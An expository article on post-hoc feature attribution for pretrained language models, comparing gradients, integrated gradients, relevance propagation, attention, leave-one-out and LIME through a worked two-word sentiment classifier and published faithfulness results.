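# Post-hoc, test-based interpretation of pretrained language models, and how far it carries across corpora and domains

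## What is explained, and how the methods differ

Post-hoc, test-based interpretation is a family of techniques for explaining what a language model does with a particular piece of text. The techniques take a trained model, leave its weights unchanged, and score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Practitioners in natural language processing (NLP) use them to debug models and to explain decisions in fields such as health care and law. Many of the techniques need only the model and the text, so an analyst can run them on kinds of text that the model's builders never used, although this does not guarantee that the scores will be correct.

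### Models, tokens and scores

A language model is a neural network that predicts words. Its builders train it on a *corpus*, a large collection of text, by hiding words and adjusting the network's weights until it predicts them well. Models such as BERT learn to restore words blanked out from the middle of a passage. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests this skill with items like a sentence about an unnamed country directly east of Belgium, where the missing word is "Germany". GPT-style models predict the next word from the words before it, and they write text by repeating that step. People use the resulting *pretrained language model* as it is, or they *fine-tune* it by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative.

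Before text reaches the network, software splits it into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a film review in which the surname of the actor Van Damme is split into "van", "dam" and "me". The network represents each token as a vector of numbers and combines these vectors over many layers. It then computes a raw number, the *logit*, for each possible answer, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

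With only two answers, "positive" and "negative", the difference between the two logits settles everything. Call the difference S, the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative". The probability of "negative" is then 1/(1 + e^S), the logistic function. Now take an artificial sentiment classifier that responds to just two words:

S = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn

Here g is 1 if "good" is present and 0 if not, and n does the same for "not". There are four possible inputs.

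| Input | S | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0.50 |
| "good" | 2 | 0.12 |
| "not" | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| "not good" | −1.5 | 0.82 |

The term −3gn is nonzero only when both words are present. It crudely models negation, since "not" carries little sentiment by itself but reverses the sentiment of "good". Real classifiers are far more complicated, but this one's whole computation fits on one line, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

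A *domain* is a kind of text, and corpora differ in domain as well as in size. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations, combines seven datasets that vary widely in both. One contains full-text reports of clinical trials averaging 4,761 tokens, another contains sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens, and a third contains film reviews. For a classifier fine-tuned on film reviews, a new film review is in-domain and a trial report is out-of-domain.

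### What counts as an explanation

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) adopts a definition of interpretability as the "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Very different kinds of explanation fit this definition. A method can show a person which tokens were important to a prediction, which training examples shaped it, what change to the input would reverse it, or an explanation written in prose. These are all *local* explanations, because they concern a single prediction. *Global* explanations describe the model as a whole, for instance by identifying what grammatical information its internal representations contain.

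*Feature attribution* is a local form of explanation that gives each token, or group of tokens, a number for its contribution to the output. Papers usually show these numbers as a heat map over the text. The numbers are meaningful only once the analyst has specified what the tokens are supposed to have contributed to. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) turns this requirement into a checklist of what the analyst should state: the output to be explained, the model score that represents it, what stays fixed, how the model produces its output, and which parts of the input may receive credit. For a classifier, most of this is settled in advance because there is one input, one class and one score for that class, and every input token may receive credit.

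Even for a classifier, the choice of score matters. A word that lowers S from 6 to 4 raises the probability of "negative" by less than 0.02, because the probability of "positive" remains close to 1. A word that lowers S from 1 to −1 raises the probability of "negative" by 0.46, although both words change S by the same amount. The choices are much harder for generated text, because each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next one, so a question about "the output" can mean several things.

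The analyst also has to decide how to represent an absent token. In the two-word classifier, absence is a zero. A real network needs a stand-in, called a *baseline*. Analysts commonly delete the token, replace it with a blank, or replace its vector with zeros. These are different inputs to the network, so they may not lead to the same score.

### Faithful and convincing are different things

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately describes what the model computed, and *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that researchers often conflate the two, and they warn that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but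 unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

The gap is clearest when a model makes a mistake. In a fictional example from Madsen and colleagues, a classifier gives the film description "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" a probability of only 0.18 of being negative. Nearly any reader would say that "unfulfilling" should decide the classification. It evidently did not, so a faithful explanation of the prediction should look odd to the reader. Human annotators mark the words a model should have used, whether or not it used them, so Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests of faithfulness that compare an explanation with those words.

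They also reject asking people to grade faithfulness directly, because anyone able to do so would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Showing that people perform better with explanations than without them is not enough either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so their decisions would improve even though every highlight misrepresented the model.

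Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever meet this standard on all inputs. An explanation approximates a much larger computation, so it loses information, and for some inputs the loss will matter. They would rather measure how faithful a method is. A method could be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful on one group of similar inputs but not on others. If they are right, a good result on film reviews is no evidence that the method is faithful on trial reports, which need their own test.

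### Two measurements

The usual way to test faithfulness without human judges is to alter the input and record what happens to the output. DeYoung and colleagues define two such measurements for a *rationale*, the subset of the input offered as the reason for a prediction. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class when it receives the full input x. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without the rationale)

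sufficiency = m(x) − m(the rationale alone)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both drops in probability, and a good rationale has *high* comprehensiveness and *low* sufficiency. If the rationale alone supports the prediction as well as the full text did, the probability barely drops, so its sufficiency is close to zero. Either figure can be negative if the model becomes more confident after losing part of its input.

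For the input "not good", the two-word classifier predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.82. If the rationale is "not", removing it leaves only "good" and lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.12, so comprehensiveness is 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70. Keeping only "not" gives a probability of 0.62, so sufficiency is 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20. If the rationale is "good", comprehensiveness is 0.20 and sufficiency is 0.70, so "not" is the better rationale by both measures.

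As a rationale, the whole phrase "not good" has a sufficiency of exactly 0, since keeping it means keeping the entire input. Its comprehensiveness is only 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, less than half the figure for "not". Removing both words leaves the classifier undecided, whereas removing only "not" leaves "good", which pushes the prediction towards "positive". Comprehensiveness therefore ranks "not" above the phrase. In a nearly identical case, Sun and colleagues rank the phrase highest. They write that when "not" is inserted before "fascinating" in a review, the span "not fascinating" contributes most.

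Neither answer is wrong, because the term −3gn belongs to the two words jointly, and a method that reports one number per word must divide it between them by some rule. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to an assumption behind all heat maps, that the parts of an input contribute independently. They do not endorse the assumption, and it is false here.

Before these measurements can be applied to methods that score every token, someone must choose how many of the top tokens count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues avoid a single cut-off by averaging over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. On film reviews, they compared several scoring methods for the same BERT-based classifier. Attention weights best matched the words human annotators had marked, at 0.417 on a measure of ranking quality where random scores reached 0.259. LIME, which fits a small linear model to the classifier's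 predictions on altered copies of the input, matched them scarcely better than chance, at 0.280. But LIME's highlights made more difference to the classifier, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores.

These figures call for some caution even in-domain. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that raised the comprehensiveness score of random tokens on the clinical-trials dataset from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's task accuracy.

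### Inputs or training examples, during training or after it

Sun and colleagues sort the methods along two lines. A *test-based* method explains a prediction by identifying the parts of the input that produced it. The name comes from "test example", the text given to a trained model, as opposed to the examples it learned from. Given the review "the movie is fascinating" and the prediction "positive", such a method should pick out "fascinating". A *training-based* method explains the same prediction by identifying the training examples that led to it.

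The other distinction is when the explaining part is created. In a *joint* method, it is a component of the model and is trained with it. A *post-hoc* method starts from a model that is already trained. The review classifies five familiar kinds of method as follows.

| Method | What the user gets | Explains by | Joint or post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | a score for each token, from gradients or from removing tokens | input | post-hoc |
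| Attention | the weights with which the network mixes information from different tokens | input | joint |
| Generated explanations | a snippet of the input, or a reason in prose | input | joint |
| Influence functions | the training examples that most affected the prediction, by estimate | training data | post-hoc |
| Nearest neighbours | the training examples with the most similar internal representations | training data | post-hoc |

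Some methods fit more than one category. A hybrid method first finds the salient word in the input and then the training examples responsible for its salience. For the review "i loved it!", one such method marked "loved" and retrieved training sentences such as "i loved this film". Sun and colleagues classify generated explanations as "joint" because most published systems train the two parts together, though they acknowledge that one can also extract a rationale from saliency scores after training.

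The "training" in "training-based" refers to training examples, not to training an explainer. Influence functions are training-based, yet they work on a finished model and train nothing. A rationale extractor, a module that selects the words a classifier may see, is test-based but usually requires a good deal of training. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses names that avoid this confusion: *feature attribution* for explanation by input, *data attribution* for explanation by training data, and *component attribution* for work that credits neurons, layers or other internal parts. A 2026 survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, keeps the distinction between input features and training samples, treating them under separate headings.

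Attention is the disputed entry in the table. An attention mechanism computes a weight for each token, which determines how strongly that token's vector enters the next step. Anyone can read these weights off a finished model by running it on a sentence, with no further training. But Sun and colleagues call attention joint because of where the weights come from, a mechanism "nested in and jointly trained with the main model". Shen and colleagues consider when the weights are used, and list them among the post-hoc saliency methods, next to gradients. Madsen and colleagues put attention under *intrinsic* methods, which depend on a model being interpretable by design.

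Attention is as easy to use as any post-hoc method for someone applying a finished model to a new corpus, because nothing more needs to be trained. But calling it joint or intrinsic is likely to mislead someone asking whether the weights faithfully explain the model, since the label suggests that a part of the model must give a true account of the whole. Training adjusted those weights to improve predictions, not to explain them accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg cite attention as a cautionary example because researchers treated it as inherently interpretable, and later studies cast doubt on its faithfulness. They argue that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any post-hoc method.

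### Explainers that need fitting of their own

*Learned explainers* are a further group that neither distinction isolates. They are separate modules fitted, on some corpus, to the outputs or activations of a finished model. They are post-hoc, since the model's own training is over and its weights do not change, but they resemble joint methods in that they are themselves trained.

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to find the important parts of an input using a *mask*, a set of numbers that determines how much of each part to hide. An analyst can search for a new mask for each input, or train a masking model once on many inputs and then obtain a mask for any new input in a single pass. Both methods are post-hoc and test-based, and both return a score for each part of the input. Only the masking model applies what it learned from a particular corpus to new texts.

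The word "post-hoc" obscures this difference. Sun and colleagues describe post-hoc interpretation in general as the work of an additional "probing model", developed once the main model is complete, and they apply the description even to saliency. This is a strange way to describe a gradient, which is calculated from the main model without a second one. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, group LIME and SHAP, which estimate importance by altering the input, with classifiers trained to detect concepts in a model's hidden states and with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into simpler features. They object that the whole group relies on approximations in place of the model's native computation. The objection fits sparse autoencoders well, since they reproduce activations with some error, but it fits gradients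 poorly, since a gradient is an exact property of the model at a given input. The doubt about gradients is whether they measure importance well.

LIME is closer to the border because it fits a small linear model for each input, using altered copies of that input. The analyst discards the model afterwards. The fit uses no corpus, so LIME starts from scratch on each new text, as a gradient calculation does.

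The difference matters when the text changes. Suppose an analyst wants to explain how a classifier fine-tuned on film reviews labels a clinical-trial report. A masking model fitted on film reviews will return a mask for the report, but the mask may be wrong simply because the model was not fitted on such text. Gradients and LIME scores do not have this weakness, but a poor baseline can still make them wrong, as can the limits of giving each token one number, which cannot express how the classifier combined two tokens such as "not good".

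## Scores computed from gradients, relevance and attention

Deep-learning software already includes the tools for computing the token scores that need the least computation. During training, it works backwards from the output through every layer, calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the result. This calculation is called a *backward pass*. After training, an analyst can extend the pass to the input to obtain the *gradient* of a score such as S, the rate at which S changes as each input number changes. Gradient methods use the backward pass unchanged, relevance methods replace its rules, and attention methods use weights that the network computes while producing its output. None of these methods fits parameters to a corpus, but they can disagree even about a two-word input.

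### Gradients at the input

In the two-word classifier, S = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn, so the gradient is 2 − 3n for "good" and −0.5 − 3g for "not". At "not good", where g and n are both 1, the gradients are −1 and −3.5. The negative score for "good" correctly describes the function near this input. Although "good" alone gives S = 2, increasing g slightly while n stays at 1 lowers S.

A language model represents each token as a vector of numbers, each with its own gradient, and the analyst has to combine these gradients into one score. One option is the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative and so cannot show whether a word counted for or against the prediction. Another is *input times gradient*, which multiplies each input number by its gradient and adds up the products. Ding and Koehn (2021) tried both in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* and found that gradient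 length performed much worse.

In a linear model, input times gradient is exactly what each feature contributed. The two-word classifier is not linear. Both its inputs are 1, so the scores are again −1 and −3.5. They add up to −4.5, although S is −1.5, because each score includes the full interaction of −3.

Gradients can also miss an effect completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, yet setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Probabilities flatten in a similar way when a classifier is confident. In a two-class model, the gradient of the probability p equals the gradient of S multiplied by p(1 − p), apart from the sign, so at p = 0.99 every score shrinks about a hundredfold. This doesn't change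 the ranking of tokens within a text, but it makes comparisons between texts misleading.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid flat regions by collecting gradients along the way from a baseline to the input. For input number i, their method, *integrated gradients*, computes

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the score, x the input and x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the average gradient of ½ by the distance of 2 between baseline and input gives x the correct score of 1.

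For "not good" with a baseline of zero, both words have the value α at each point on the path. The gradient for "good" is 2 − 3α, which averages +0.5, and the gradient for "not" is −0.5 − 3α, which averages −2.0. The two scores add up to −1.5, which equals S at the input minus S at the baseline. This property is called *completeness*, and it holds for any function that is continuous and has well-behaved gradients almost everywhere. Some analysts average the scores over many random baselines, and the averaged scores then add up to the output minus the mean output at the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes.

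Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding steps if it is too far off. This checks only the arithmetic, because −1.5 can be divided between two words in infinitely many ways.

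The method also identified trigger words in a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. It highlighted "how many" in questions with numerical answers, as expected, but it also showed that "charles" triggered yes/no answers. A human annotator would be unlikely to mark "charles", so that finding is more useful for debugging the network.

### Baselines and paths

If the baseline is one half for both words instead of zero, integrated gradients give "good" −0.125 and "not" −1.375. The total is still −1.5, but the score for "good" has changed from positive to negative. The gradient for "good" is positive until both words reach two-thirds and negative after that. A path that starts at one half skips most of the positive stretch, so the negative part outweighs what remains.

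Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score close to zero and conveys no signal. Both baselines have an S of exactly 0, so the score gives no reason to choose between them. The no-signal requirement favours the zero baseline, because the other leaves a word half present rather than absent.

What counts as no signal is less clear in a real language model. The usual choice is a vector of zeros for every token, which Sundararajan and colleagues concede is not a valid input to a text network. They defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. But this argument depends on which words were unimportant in training. A technical term that seldom mattered in film reviews might have a small vector and still be crucial in a trial report.

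The scores also depend on the route from baseline to input. A straight line between word vectors passes through points that correspond to no word, and Nguyen cites two methods, from 2021 and 2023, that follow other routes and obtain different scores. In the two-word classifier, a path that adds "good" first and then "not" gives "good" +2 and "not" −3.5. The reverse order gives "good" −1 and "not" −0.5. Averaging over the orders, as Shapley values do, gives the same +0.5 and −2.0 as the straight line from zero, though the two methods differ on other functions.

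The case for the straight-line path rests on axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues draw on a result from the economics of cost sharing. The result implies that only path-based methods always satisfy four requirements: completeness, a score of zero for inputs that the function ignores, scores that add when functions add, and equal scores for networks that compute the same function. Among single paths, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that such proofs strengthen the case for integrated gradients, but points out that each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs also leave open the choice of baseline, which changed the sign of the score for "good".

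### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Researchers originally designed it to score pixels in image classifiers. Each unit passes its share, or relevance, to the units below it in proportion to what they contributed to its input. Leaving out bias terms, which are constants that the network adds to its sums, the rule is

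Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε·sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) ] × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the activation of lower unit i multiplied by its weight towards upper unit j. The small number ε prevents division by something close to zero. If an upper unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contribute 4 and −1, they receive 8 and −2. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, relevance passes unchanged through an activation function, and the total in every layer equals the output score. This principle is *conservation*. In practice ε and the bias terms can absorb some of the total.

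DeepLIFT distributes the output in the same way but uses differences from a reference input, its baseline. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, the fraction becomes (zᵢⱼ − z̄ᵢⱼ) / (Σₖ zₖⱼ − Σₖ z̄ₖⱼ), where the barred values come from running the network on the reference. The total to distribute is the output minus the reference output. In the flat example above, DeepLIFT compares x = 2 with x = 0 in a single step and assigns the entire output change of 1 to x.

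Large steps may make the scores depend on how a network is wired. For example, two networks take non-negative inputs a and b. The first computes max(0, a − b − 1) in a single step. The second computes max(0, a − 1), subtracts b, and replaces a negative result with 0. They give the same output for every input. But for a = 3 and b = 1, with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT scores a and b at +1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and at +2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients give +1.5 and −0.5 in both.

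Sundararajan and colleagues showed that both DeepLIFT and LRP have this property, which they consider a defect because training could produce either wiring by chance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the finding. But the property may not be a defect if an explanation is supposed to describe the computation as well as the relation between input and output. Two networks that reach the same answer by different routes might then need different explanations.

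### Relevance in transformers

The LRP rule assumes that each unit computes a weighted sum whose weights are the same for every input. Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and the GPT models, break this assumption. Their attention layers multiply token vectors by attention weights, and both depend on the input. Their normalisation layers rescale each vector by a number calculated from that vector.

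The term −3gn raises the same difficulty on a small scale. LRP divides the output of −1.5 into +2 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −3 for their product, and the analyst then needs a rule for assigning the −3 to the two words. Treating "not" as a fixed weight assigns all of it to "good", so "good" scores −1 and "not" scores −0.5. Treating "good" as the fixed weight gives +2 for "good" and −3.5 for "not". An even split gives +0.5 for "good" and −2.0 for "not". Different paths gave the same three answers, and conservation doesn't determine which is right because all three add up to −1.5.

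Early work applied LRP to only part of the transformer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to measure the relevance of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, but did not propagate relevance back to the tokens. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, implementations from 2022 applied LRP rules inside the attention blocks but not in the feed-forward blocks between them.

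Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended the rules to attention layers to follow relevance through the entire model. This takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass. In their own tests on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, they report more faithful scores than existing methods gave, though all three models are now old. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a compact version of this approach. This form of LRP multiplies the input by a gradient, but calculates the gradient with altered rules at activation functions, attention and normalisation, so the quality of the scores depends on those rules.

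Two papers from 2025 extend LRP. Transformers receive information about word order as well as the words themselves, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions fail to attribute relevance to positions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims to reduce the work of writing new rules for each architecture. It attaches rules to the elementary operations that the software already records to calculate gradients, then passes relevance back through that record.

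Relevance can still disagree with direct experiment. Deleting "good" from "not good" moves S by 1 toward "positive", so by that test "good" contributed −1, whereas the even split gives it +0.5. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this kind of disagreement in full-sized models.

### Attention weights and their gradients

An attention head compares a query vector q with a key vector kᵢ for each token and turns the results into weights:

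aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head multiplies each token's *value vector* by its weight and passes on the sum. A transformer has many heads in many layers, each with its own weights. *Attention rollout* combines these weights across layers to estimate how much information from each token reaches the output.

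An attention weight shows how much of a value vector passes through, but not what the vector contains. Suppose a head gives "plot" a weight of 0.7 and "awful" a weight of 0.3, and their value vectors change S by 0.1 and −4 per unit of weight. Their contributions are then 0.07 and −1.2, so the word with less attention has by far the larger effect on S. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient recovers these signed contributions and requires one backward pass, but it leaves out how the tokens determined the weights. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) combines gradients, LRP and attention rollout, and keeps only the relevance that flows through the heads it identifies as important.

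| Method | What it needs | Passes through the model | Total of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | gradients | one forward, one backward | no fixed meaning |
| Input times gradient | gradients | one forward, one backward | the output, if the model is linear |
| Integrated gradients | gradients and a baseline | one forward and one backward per step, often 20–300 steps | output minus baseline output |
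| LRP | weights, activations and a rule for each operation | one forward, one modified backward | the output, apart from ε and bias terms |
| DeepLIFT | the same, and a reference input | two forward, one modified backward | output minus reference output |
| Attention weights | the model's internal weights for each token | one forward | 1 for each head |
| Attention times gradient | attention weights and gradients | one forward, one backward | no fixed meaning |

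The debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions began with older networks. As Sun and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two properties that faithful attention weights should have: they should agree with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, and changing them should change the prediction. Their models were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, with a standard attention layer on top. Neither property held consistently across text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Jain and Wallace could often shuffle the weights, or find very different ones, and get almost the same prediction.

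Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each input, in a network trained to use the original ones. They instead trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the new weights were less useful than the originals in a simpler classifier. On some datasets, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so there was little for attention to explain. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

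Their reply shows that learned attention carries information about the task, but not that the most heavily weighted word decided a particular prediction, which is what a heat map implies. Neither side's experiments settle how attention behaves in a transformer, where many attention layers interact.

### Randomised networks

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) devised a simpler test of heat maps for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working down from the output layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also checked the maps of networks trained on shuffled labels. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one cannot explain what the network learned.

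When the model's weights were randomized, maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass at activation functions, barely changed. Maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient still showed an outline of the original image.

Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that the similarity between integrated gradients scores from trained and random networks came from the analysis. It had ignored the signs of the scores and had counted pixels that scored zero simply because they matched the baseline. They reported that the scores were uncorrelated once both problems were corrected. A heat map without signs could still mislead a reader. The same can happen with text, since multiplying by a word's vector tends to give words with long vectors large scores, whatever the network has learned.

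The test is easy to pass. All the ways of dividing up "not good" described above depend on the classifier's weights, yet they disagree about whether "good" helped or hurt.

### Tests on language models

Ding and Koehn studied language models rather than images, comparing plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the input. In one test they replaced nouns without changing the grammar, turning "The nun bought the son a gift" into "The woman bought the boy a gift". In another they trained a smaller model to imitate the original. They expected a faithful method to give similar scores for the original and altered sentences, and for the two models.

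For a transformer, the correlation between scores on the original and the smaller model was 0.57 to 0.69 for SmoothGrad, 0.22 to 0.45 for integrated gradients and 0.10 to 0.29 for plain gradients. With an older recurrent architecture, integrated gradients usually did better than SmoothGrad. Ding and Koehn concluded that analysts should test a method on the exact model they are studying, since even changing the number of layers could alter the results. However, a low correlation is ambiguous, because a model with fewer layers may reach the same answers in a different way.

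Integrated gradients can also fail to satisfy completeness in more recent models. Nguyen applied the method to OLMoE-1B-7B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many sub-networks. Moving along the path from baseline to input can switch a token abruptly from one sub-network to another, which makes the output jump in a way the gradients do not capture. Over 60 questions, the median discrepancy was 56 per cent of the expected total with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200, so adding steps did not reliably help. When Nguyen fixed the sub-networks to those used for the real input, the discrepancy fell to 17 per cent at 200 steps, but the scores then explained a slightly different function, in which the choice of sub-networks cannot change.

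The incomplete scores were still informative. For 91 per cent of the outputs tested, removing tokens in the order given by these scores lowered the model's score faster than removing them at random. The size of the discrepancy was only weakly related to success on this test, so completeness is a poor guide to faithfulness. Nguyen also cites a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that even methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than guessing at tasks such as finding spurious features. The rankings of the prompt's tokens also depended on which score was explained, correlating at only 0.47 to 0.62 across a token's logit, probability and log probability.

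Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that first-order gradients are themselves the problem. Their score for token i is

Mᵢ × (βHᵢ + γKᵢ)

where M comes from attention rollout weighted by the size of the value vectors, and K measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the analyst masks the token. H uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to measure how quickly the gradient itself changes. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 by default.

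Second derivatives detect some effects that gradients miss, but not all. They are also zero on the flat part of the earlier function. HETA also computes its curvature term separately for each token's vector, so for the score S the term would be zero for both words, because −3gn curves only when g and n change together. In such cases HETA has to rely on masking.

Pramanik and colleagues report a large advantage for HETA. On Llama-3.1-70B, in a test that places distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", HETA scored 9.9 on a graded version of comprehensiveness, compared with 0.13 for integrated gradients and −1.48 for attention rollout. On GPT-J, an older and smaller model, integrated gradients scored 1.87, higher than most of the other methods compared with HETA.

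Another of their results is hard to accept as printed. They joined a passage containing the answer to a question with an irrelevant passage, then subtracted the irrelevant passage's share of the attribution from the relevant passage's share. HETA's scores are never negative and the shares should add up to 1, so the difference cannot exceed 1, but the reported values for HETA lie between 4.25 and 5.10. GPT-4o and GPT-5, not people, labelled the relevant words, and agreement with those labels would in any case measure plausibility more than faithfulness. The comparison also omits LRP, so it doesn't show whether HETA improves on AttnLRP, which needs only one backward pass.

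## Scores computed by removing parts of the input

An analyst can score the words in a text by removing some of them and recording how the model's output changes. This only requires sending text to the model and reading back its probabilities, which is not enough to compute gradients or relevance scores. Leave-one-out deletion, LIME and Shapley values all work this way, but they differ in which combinations of words they remove and how they turn the results into scores. All three have the same problem, which is that a text with words missing may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

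### Leave-one-out deletion

Leave-one-out deletion removes one token at a time and scores that token by the change in the output. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the score of word i as

f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

where f(y | x) is the probability of the predicted label y for the text x. A text of L tokens takes L + 1 model calls, one for the full text and one for each deletion. If there are two classes, the analyst can also recover S from the probabilities, since S is the logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative".

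In the two-word classifier, S is −1.5 for "not good". Deleting "good" leaves "not", which has an S of −0.5, so "good" scores −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0. Deleting "not" leaves "good", which has an S of 2, so "not" scores −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. Input times gradient gave the same scores because S changes at a constant rate when only one word changes. Each score correctly measures the effect of deleting one word, but the scores again add up to −4.5 instead of −1.5 because both include the −3 from the negation term.

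Leave-one-out can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and a classifier lowers S by 4 if at least one of them is present. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, so both words score zero, even though together they lower S by 4.

On the probability scale, a word's leave-one-out score equals the comprehensiveness of a rationale consisting of only that word, which was 0.70 for "not" and 0.20 for "good". A test based on comprehensiveness is therefore biased towards leave-one-out, since both perform the same operation.

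### LIME

LIME removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier without looking inside. The software picks a random number of words to keep, picks the words at random, and records the classifier's output for the shortened text. After doing this many times, it fits a linear model g, with one coefficient for each word, that minimises

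Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is a shortened copy and D is its distance from the original text x. The width σ determines how quickly a copy's weight falls as it becomes less like the original. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a fixed number of words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero. It then refits the model with only those words and uses the coefficients as the scores.

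The analyst decides how many copies to use. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, but explaining each prediction from an image network took about 10 minutes. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the training corpus. LIME can work with an interface that returns only a label, because f can be a yes-or-no value instead of a probability.

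Such scores can show that a classifier relies on words unrelated to its task. In an example from the LIME paper, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts, but LIME traced one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those belonged to "Atheism". The classifier would probably have failed on posts from elsewhere, which its accuracy on similar posts could not show.

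The choice of weights π(z) can decide whether a word appears to have helped or hurt, so it deserves more attention than it usually gets. The text "not good" has four possible copies, counting the full text and the empty one. If all four have equal weight, a linear fit to S gives "good" a score of +0.5 and "not" a score of −2.0. If the full text has a weight of 1, the one-word copies 0.5 each and the empty text 0.1, the scores become −0.4 and −2.9. As the weight of the empty text approaches zero, the scores approach the leave-one-out values of −1.0 and −3.5.

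No choice of finite weights makes the fit exact, because a linear model has no term for two words acting together. With equal weights, the fitted model's value for "not good" is −0.75 instead of −1.5. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a classifier is highly non-linear close to the input, and they suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the sampled copies. This check is useful and requires no extra model calls.

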